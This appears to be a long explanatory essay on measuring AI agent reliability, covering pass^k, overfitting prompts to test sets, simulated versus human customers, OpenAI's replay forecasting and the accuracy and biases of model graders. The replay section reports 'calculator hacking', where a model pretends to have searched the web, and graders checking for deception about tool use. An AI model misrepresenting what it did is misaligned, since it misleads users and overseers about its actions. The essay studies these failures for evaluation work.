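Repeated runs also give two measures with similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the tries are independent and each has chance p of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is 43%.

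Pass@k suits a coding tool whose user can try several attempts and keep the one that works. The shop can't do the same with payments to a customer. If eight customers write in about the same cracked lamp, the chance that all of them get the right answer is only 43%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes this kind of consistency from average success and warns that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

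The 43% depends on the assumption that every case has the same pass rate. An average of 90% can come about in other ways:

| How the average of 90% arises | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 90% of the time | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Half the cases always pass, half pass 80% of the time | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 90% of the cases always pass, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

Real agents' results can differ greatly from the first row. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of all tries. If it had had that same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of them, but it did so on 47.5%. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind Opus 5 on single tries and 30 points behind on succeeding all 20 times. A buyer who compared only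 their average success rates would miss most of the 30-point gap.

Whether a failure is constant or occasional affects repairs, because a developer can reproduce a constant failure much more easily. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. It then compares two set-ups by the number of successes on each task, so an improvement from one success to two still counts.

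Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass^k for each case and then averaging, instead of raising the overall pass rate to a power. Suppose a case passes 9 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to pick three of those runs, and 84 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3, the chance that three runs all pass, is 70%. Cubing 0.9 gives 73%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

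Tries of the same case can also share a cause of failure. If the shop's test payment service goes down for an hour, all eight tries fail together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that such links between runs often make the simple power formula wrong. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A team that runs every try on the same set-up won't see that effect, however many tries it makes.

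### Tuning on the test set

Developers usually run a test set, read the failures, edit the prompt and run the same cases again. The score then starts to overstate how good the product is.

Luck alone can lift a prompt past the release threshold. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts that all have a true pass rate of 88%, and any two of them get different results on 20 of the 200 cases. The highest-scoring of the ten will score about 90.4% on average, enough to pass, although it is no better than the others.

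Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied this effect in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), using eleven models and exam questions in mathematics and law. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Those figures probably overstate the inflation, because the reference value gives weight to all the shortlisted prompts, including the weaker ones. In a closer comparison drawn from their results, choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half, over ten random splits, gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than using the same questions for both. An error of that size can still reverse a close decision between a tuned prompt and the default.

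The usual remedy is to keep some cases back and use them only for the final score. If the shop keeps back 60 of its 200 cases, that score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so removing the bias makes the score much less precise. The protection also weakens each time the developer looks at the final score and goes back to edit the prompt, because the reserved cases then become part of the tuning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding new examples periodically, and lists poor results on reworded test cases as a symptom of overfitting, which means fitting the product to the test instead of the task.

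Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than theory predicts. Researchers tuned image classifiers against the public CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years before others built new sets to match. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, and little from overfitting. But those test sets contain thousands of images, while the shop has only 200 cases. A developer can also read a failed case and write its answer into the prompt. A new line saying that five-month-old kettles don't qualify will fix the kettle case but not the same mistake about a five-month-old toaster.

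## Do test results carry over to real users?

A test set covers only the situations its writers thought of, in the words they chose. A customer of the refund shop may type only "lamp broke", or start with a refund and switch halfway to a missing parcel. *How Lyft Built a Self-Serve AI Agent Platform for Customer Support* (Sharma, 2026) describes assistants at the ride-hailing company that handled ordinary requests well but failed on edge cases. A prompt might explain what to do when a driver disputes a fare, but not what to do when the driver changes the subject mid-conversation.

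Test cases with a single customer message also miss problems that arise in long conversations. Chat products usually resend the whole conversation to the model with every new message, including the model's own earlier replies, "right or wrong and unflagged either way" (*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, 2026). If the refund assistant misreads the delivery date in its second reply, the mistake stays in its input for the rest of the chat.

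The things the product depends on also change. The shop may rewrite its returns page, a courier may rename a field in its tracking data, and the supplier may update the model. If the test cases still use old copies of the page and the tracking data, the pass rate measures how the product performs under conditions that real users no longer face.

The test environment may also differ from the live one in ways nobody has noticed. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused it to be deleted again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews,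 automated tests or its own staff's use of the product. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions.

Another of the three changes was an instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing before the release showed no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one that it had not run before the release showed a 3% drop.

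### Simulated users

To test whole conversations, a team can have a second model play the customer. The team gives this simulated user a goal, some facts and a persona. For the cracked lamp, the instructions might say that the customer wants £30 back on order 4471, has no photo to hand and is in a hurry. The simulated user writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and the two continue until the simulated user ends the chat or they reach a turn limit. The scorers then grade the conversation and the records it left.

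Lyft built a simulator of this kind for its support assistants. According to *Building Production-Scale AI Agent Evaluation Systems for Customer Care*, ZenML's summary of a Lyft talk, the assistants' tool calls return prepared answers from a configuration file, so no test reaches a live system.

Lyft's Nick Ung described the results at LangChain's Interrupt conference in May 2026. DeVries (2026), who attended, reports in *Production is the New Prototype* that the assistant succeeded in 90% of the simulated conversations but performed poorly in live use. The simulated riders had been too polite, patient and detailed, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. In a talk at a later conference, *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, Ung and Sharma (2026) attribute the difference to model makers training their models to be helpful assistants, which leads a model playing a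 customer to explain its problem patiently and in full.

Lyft then fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on real users' messages. It also wrote personas such as the "bypasser", who wants a human immediately and gives the AI no chance. The assistant's scores fell, which Ung and Sharma regard as a good sign because an easy test is a poor guide to live performance. DeVries adds that the gap between test and live results shrank. None of these accounts gives a figure for either change, and ZenML describes the fine-tuning as something Lyft was still exploring. The original failure is easy to believe, since a company gains little by inventing it, but there is less evidence that the remedy worked. Lower scores don't prove that the simulator became more realistic, because nonsensical messages would also lower them.

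### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated users on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers gave the same 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent in the main comparison. They hired the people online and gave them written instructions for playing the customer.

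The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. People wrote short messages 29% of the time and polite ones 15% of the time, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", leaving the agent to find out which Sarah and which order.

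More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. The study also included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write like humans, which is roughly Lyft's approach. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with each of the four, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

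Prompting simulators to act more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from telling a simulator to be less polite, which reduced the mismatch for the groups it had represented worst.

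Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent's success rate with simulated users was 60%, its rate with people was only 39%, while on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, its rate with people was 30.8%. Part of the second gap is probably chance, because the researchers picked those tasks after five simulated runs had all failed, and more runs might have produced a few successes.

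Changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's score on the full retail set from 67.0% to 75.9%. If the refund shop switches to a newer simulator between two tests, it could easily mistake a higher score for an improvement in its assistant.

An average over simulated users can also hide differences between groups of customers. In the American part of the study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of those with people. They more often blamed the human customers, who misunderstood something or left out part of the request.

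Those human customers were playing a role, and some of their errors may come from misreading the instructions. A real customer with a broken lamp knows what they want, though they may not know their order number. Both studies therefore measure the gap between simulators and people acting as customers. The gap between simulators and real customers could be larger or smaller.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the benchmark's automatic check of the end state often gave a different result from the judgments of the people who had the conversations. Those people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They aren't necessarily right, since they may have believed a false claim of success, but the disagreement shows that passing the check doesn't reliably predict what customers will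 think.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, broad comparisons. They suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same version does better. The refund shop could ask a few colleagues who don't work on the assistant to try some cases each. This would take an afternoon and would probably reveal the problem Lyft found only after release.

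### Tests from real conversations

The shop already has messages from real customers. Lyft uses old support conversations as starting points for test cases, then varies the details to cover more situations. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, recommends reading about 100 varied conversations and noting anything that went wrong. It recommends continuing until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure, then turning confirmed failures into test cases. The guide adds that a team whose product passes every test is probably not testing it hard enough.

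Past failures are useful for checking that fixed faults stay fixed, but they aren't representative of live use. To estimate live performance, the shop needs a random sample of recent conversations, including routine ones. Someone also has to remove customers' personal details from the sample.

Sharma says Lyft gets recent material for a new assistant by releasing it to 5–10% of traffic. The company samples and grades the resulting conversations before releasing the assistant to everyone. The inputs are as realistic as they can be, but some customers have to use an assistant that hasn't yet passed this check.

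### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI tries to get realistic inputs without exposing customers to the new version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers start with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. A model grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on live conversations and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

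OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 of the 13 right.

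The replays did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, they came closer than that forecast to the live rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but showed no overall advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. They were also closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate had changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which rates will do so.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about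 2.5-fold. Using conversations with an older model reduced the forecasts' accuracy less than they had expected.

The method can still find faults that nobody has written a test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. This was a retrospective check on one fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that the method would find rarer ones. The same grader also produces both the forecasts and the live rates, so both would miss any kind of failure it can't detect, and the forecast would still look accurate.

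Recent conversations from the product give the best estimates. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. A new company with no conversations of its own could start with someone else's, but its estimates would probably be less accurate.

Replaying a conversation is harder when the product can take actions. The refund assistant mustn't call the real payment tool during a test, and the database now shows that the shop has already refunded the lamp. The shop would have to restore the order records to their state on the day of the conversation. OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem with its employees' coding agents, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, when a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run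 only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model also had the original run, the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only connections to other services.

### What replay can't show

In a replayed conversation, each customer message after the first responds to the old version of the assistant. Suppose the old refund assistant asked for a photo of a cracked lamp and the customer replied, "Here it is." The new assistant offers the refund straight away, so that reply no longer makes sense, and a team that feeds it in anyway is testing a conversation that would never happen. Other customers left when the old assistant asked for a photo, so their logs end there. The shop changed its prompt to keep those customers, but it can't learn from replay whether they would have stayed.

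*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) sets out the problem formally for systems that learn from stored dialogues. In simplified notation, let h be a conversation up to some customer message, and s(h) the new version's score on its next reply. Then

replay result = average of s(h) over conversations with the old version

live result = average of s(h) over conversations with the new version

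The two averages should be nearly the same for a customer's opening message, because neither version has replied yet. The difference between the averages can grow with each reply.

Testing a model on a fixed conversation history can make its scores too high or too low. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark that scores each turn after a fixed, correct history, warns that a model can pick up the style and tool use of the earlier replies. The model's scores on later turns may then be too high. If the history contains an early mistake by the old assistant, the new one inherits it and may do worse than if it had handled the whole conversation itself.

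A team can let a simulated customer take over after the first new reply, but simulated customers are too patient and polite. OpenAI regenerates only one reply, and its preliminary experiments with several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. This result gives some support for using single replies to count bad replies, but it is weaker evidence for a refund assistant, whose success depends on whether the customer gets the money.

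Replay also misses rare failures. In its own experiments, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A shop with 5,000 stored conversations can measure only behaviour that is much more common. Customers may also change their behaviour because the product has changed. If customers learn that the shop no longer asks for photos for small orders, some will claim refunds on undamaged lamps, and the old conversations may contain no examples of this.

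### The case for testing before launch

Pre-launch tests are still useful. The kettle case costs very little to run, and if a new prompt makes the assistant pay that refund every time, the developer learns of it before any customer does. If the fault is found after launch, it costs £45 per kettle or leaves customers without money the shop owes them. A written test can also include a situation that is rare in real traffic but would do serious harm. OpenAI keeps its targeted tests and attack tests for this reason and describes replay as a complement to them.

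Tests also save time when the underlying model changes. Anthropic says that teams with a good test set can upgrade to a new model in days, while those without one face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models, but the reasoning is sound, because without a test set someone has to recheck all the old behaviour by hand.

A 92% pass rate is therefore much better evidence that a version still handles known cases than that it will serve 92% of real customers well. The shop should expect its live results to differ, so it has good reason to start with only a tenth of its customers. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

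## How accurate are automated graders?

When a model grader marks the shop's 200 test cases, a 92% pass rate means only that the grader passed 184 replies. It may have passed some bad replies and failed some good ones. To find out how many, the shop has to compare the grader's verdicts with those of a careful person who can check the refund policy and order records.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

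Suppose the shop's refunds manager and a model grader score the same 200 replies from an early version of the assistant. Each passes 160 of them, or 80%, but they don't pass the same 160. If the manager is always right, the results look like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Bad reply | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two agree on 170 of the 200 replies, or 85%. The grader's sensitivity, the share of good replies it passes, is 145 out of 160, or 91%. Its specificity, the share of bad replies it fails, is 25 out of 40, or about 63%. The grader therefore passes more than a third of the bad replies, which the 85% agreement rate doesn't show.

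Some of that agreement is luck. If both raters passed 80% of the replies at random, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that passed every reply would agree with the manager 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

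Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. If the assistant improved until only 5% of its replies were bad, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would agree with the manager 89% of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.32. Kappa can therefore fall without the grader getting worse, and the shop needs sensitivity and specificity to predict how many failures the grader will miss.

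### Agreement with people

People who defend model graders often cite a figure of "over 80%" agreement with humans. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

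Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two answering models, from 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was much better. When a team compares two versions of the same prompt, agreement is probably near the lower end of that range.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report a far larger comparison, run in March and April 2026. They tested 21 graders from nine providers, ranging from Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The graders made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains human preferences from the 2023 study. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains pairs of answers labeled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench contains pairs with one answer marked as better.

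| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole gap. If people chose "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be a third, and correcting a raw agreement of 85% for it would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report 0.48.

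Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. GPT-4's 66% agreement from 2023, which counts ties, becomes a kappa of 0.49 after the same correction. About half of the gap may therefore come from disagreement over ties. Ties matter to the shop because a small prompt edit leaves many replies equally good, and a grader that picks a winner anyway adds noise to the comparison.

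A grader's rank on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, a drop of 14 places according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to its tables. Some of the changes in rank mean little, because neighbouring graders on MT-Bench differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. But the same graders' scores differed widely on JudgeBench, so a team that picked a grader by its MT-Bench score could end up with one that judges facts poorly.

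Graders have become much better at recognising correct answers. GPT-4o scored about 57% in the original *JudgeBench* tests. Norman and colleagues used a different procedure and got 67% from GPT-4o and 96% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because both scores come from the same procedure, the gap of roughly 30 points between them is a fairer measure of progress than the rise from 57%. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even, so the newer graders might do better with full reasoning.

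### Leniency

A company looking for failures needs high specificity, and graders have done worst on this measure. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore, used an existing set of 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models, dating from 2023 to mid-2025, wrote feedback on every program and then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

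Most of the graders recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, which included wrong fixes and comments on code that the student hadn't written. A grader will accept plausible feedback unless it finds the flaw, and to do that it has to work out what the program does, what the student intended, and whether both the diagnosis and the suggested fix are right.

Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a grader could miss most of the invalid feedback and still have high overall accuracy. A grader that accepted 96% of valid feedback (its sensitivity) and rejected 25% of invalid feedback (its specificity) would be right about 91% of the time, while accepting everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the research group AICET, compares such grading to "rubber-stamping".

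Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 82%, so a team choosing by accuracy would reject the grader that catches the most invalid feedback. However, out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail about 190, and only 40 of those would be invalid.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), a test of 13 graders on exam-style answers, also found a bias towards leniency. Even the best graders' scores differed from people's by up to 5 points.

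Suppose 92% of the shop's conversations are good, and its grader has the 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity from the Singapore study. The reported pass rate will be 94.3%. If a bad prompt edit then doubles the share of failures from 8% to 16%, the reported rate will fall only to 92.6%. With a sample of 200 conversations, the shop couldn't tell that drop from chance.

Reading only the conversations that the grader failed won't uncover the bad ones it passed. Out of 1,000 conversations, 80 are bad. The grader fails 20 of them, along with about 37 good ones. The other 60 bad conversations are among the roughly 943 that it passes.

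Models from 2026 may be less lenient graders. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested graders on pairs of answers in which one reached a correct conclusion through nonsensical reasoning. After a correction for chance, GPT-3.5 overlooked the nonsense in 35 of 100 pairs, and five models from 2026 overlooked it in 2 to 10. But the flaws were blatant, such as working out the price of a magazine from the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A wrong refund explained in a calm and confident tone is harder to spot, so the shop should measure specificity on its own failures.

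### Order, length and tone

Graders can also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Lukassen and colleagues measured this by giving a grader two answers, one known to be better, and changing one thing about the prompt. Some verdicts change even when a grader receives the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted that rate. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts. The 2026 models are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

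| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer with repetition | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer with repetition | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |

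Order bias arises only when a grader compares two outputs. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of very similar answers in a 2023 test, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. They suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but tested neither explanation.

A grader can give highly repeatable verdicts and still have position bias. When Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B several times on the same pairs, its verdicts hardly changed (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). But it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased grader would be near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same bias. A team that checked only for repeatable verdicts would rate both among the best graders available.

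The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same output wins twice. This doubles the cost, and with a strongly biased grader it loses a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of freely downloadable models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55% of pairs, so those comparisons became ties.

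Early graders tended to reward length. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. By spring 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. The 2026 models in the table go further and penalise padding. This is still an error because they were instructed to ignore length, though a customer might also prefer the shorter answer.

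The figures for tone and citations are the largest, and they probably overstate the bias. In the tone test, both answers were correct but one was clearer, so a changed verdict could be justified if the rewrite made the clearer answer harder to follow. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so marking an answer down for one may be good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Still, if a prompt edit makes the refund assistant more emotional, the new version could lose a comparison even though its refund decisions are the same.

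The same study covers typed decision models, a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each allowed answer without an explanation. At the median, the 2026 language models cost 37 times as much per judgment. But swapping the order changed 8% to 24% of the typed models' verdicts, so a team that switches to save money has to deal with order bias again.

### Preference for related models

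A grader may favour its own model's answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues said their data couldn't settle whether this was self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, separates bias from quality by comparing the ranks that different graders give the same response, so a model that writes strong answers doesn't look biased merely because it ranks them highly.

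Awuni and colleagues apply the same idea to families of models. Each family's grader compared answers from all four families, and no model graded its own output. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the grader in their own family than from the other graders. A simpler method compares a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. This method misleadingly showed a strong bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

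Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The graders predicted text from related models more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference. Using human verdicts to control for quality left the effect as large as before.

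These models date from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. But a 7-point advantage would be enough to reverse many close decisions, so the refund shop has another reason to use a grader from a third company when choosing between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one.

### RAND's stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that lets a team run tests like these on its own grader. The tool has a language model write altered versions of a sample of outputs. A person can accept, edit or reject each version before the grader scores it.

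Some of the alterations should change the grader's verdict, such as rewriting a good reply so that it clearly breaks the rubric. Paraphrasing a reply, changing its length, or adding blank lines, spaces or indentation should not affect the verdict. The tool also sends identical copies to check whether the score stays the same. For agents, it edits the record of the run to add or remove a violation.

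Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Their results only weakly support their conclusion that layout changes hurt graders more than paraphrases do. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the graders matched the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% of the time after a paraphrase. But they matched it only 38% of the time on identical copies, so layout can't explain most of the errors. On a set of yes-or-no questions about dangerous misuse, paraphrases hurt the graders more than layout changes did. Each test of this kind used about ten items, so a single item could change a grader's score by about ten percentage points.

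The agent tests suggest that leniency varies by model. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this part, missed the violation in 5 of the 16 runs that had one and wrongly failed 1 of 16 acceptable runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly failed 4 acceptable runs. Sixteen runs of each kind are too few to rank the two models. The shop could test its own grader the same way, by taking 50 good refund conversations, changing the amount or inventing a policy in each, and counting how many of the altered ones the grader still passes.

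### What happens when the grader changes

A team's grader may change because the vendor retires the model or because the team wants a cheaper or better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the grader. The graders were four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a statistically significant gain, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

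None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference, and no grader was best on all four datasets. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. More accurate graders tended to change fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places, but MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of the four releases, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. The study covers only two model families, and Norman and colleagues found large gains between generations on JudgeBench, so an upgrade can help, but a team would need to check whether it does on its own task.

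Two graders that are each right on 85% of cases can still disagree with each other on as many as 30%. Zheng and colleagues expected that changing the grader would shift scores for single outputs more than comparisons between outputs.

Going by the Singapore figures, if 92% of the shop's conversations were truly good, a typical grader in that study would pass 94% of all conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass 81%. Switching from the first to the second would make a release check set at 90% start blocking every version, even though the assistant had not changed. Before switching, the shop should run both graders on the same stored replies, have someone read the ones they disagree on, and set a new baseline.

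### Where graders do well

Graders do much better when a question is narrow and the text contains what they need to answer it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on eight yes-or-no tasks. The tasks included spotting personal information, flagging text that could damage a brand, and deciding whether two short statements mean the same thing.

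GPT-4o and several downloadable models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels when given a suitable prompt. Models of this size needed an average F1 score above 0.9 to pass the first round. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real problems with the share of real problems that the grader flags. A grader that caught only a quarter of the problems couldn't score above 0.4, so these graders weren't lenient in the way the Singapore ones were. However, one person wrote all the labels, and the datasets contained only 534 items in total.

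Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their study because content filters blocked inputs that seemed illegal or harmful. If a grader's filters block such inputs, a company gets no verdict on some of the outputs it most needs to check. In the Singapore study, about 10% of verdicts were missing or unusable, mostly because the graders' output didn't match the required format.

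Giving the grader a reference answer can also help a lot. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 would accept a wrong answer to a maths problem that it could solve when asked separately. It accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still accepted the wrong answer 6 times, often because it copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate call and was given that solution as a reference, the errors fell to 3. The sample was tiny and the model is old, but the shop can apply the idea more reliably because its policy and order records determine the right refund without a model.

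Graders seem to do better on yes-or-no questions than on scales. In RAND's tests, graders averaged about 60% to 79% accuracy on two sets of yes-or-no questions and 37% to 53% on the essays with six possible scores. Part of the difference arises because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a sixth of the time on a six-point scale, and because the test counted a score of 4 instead of 5 as completely wrong.

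People don't agree perfectly either, which limits how accurate any grader can appear. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers in the field compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 66.5% of them, a kappa of 0.48. A third person's labels had already been excluded for poor quality. Such disagreement may reflect different criteria as well as carelessness.

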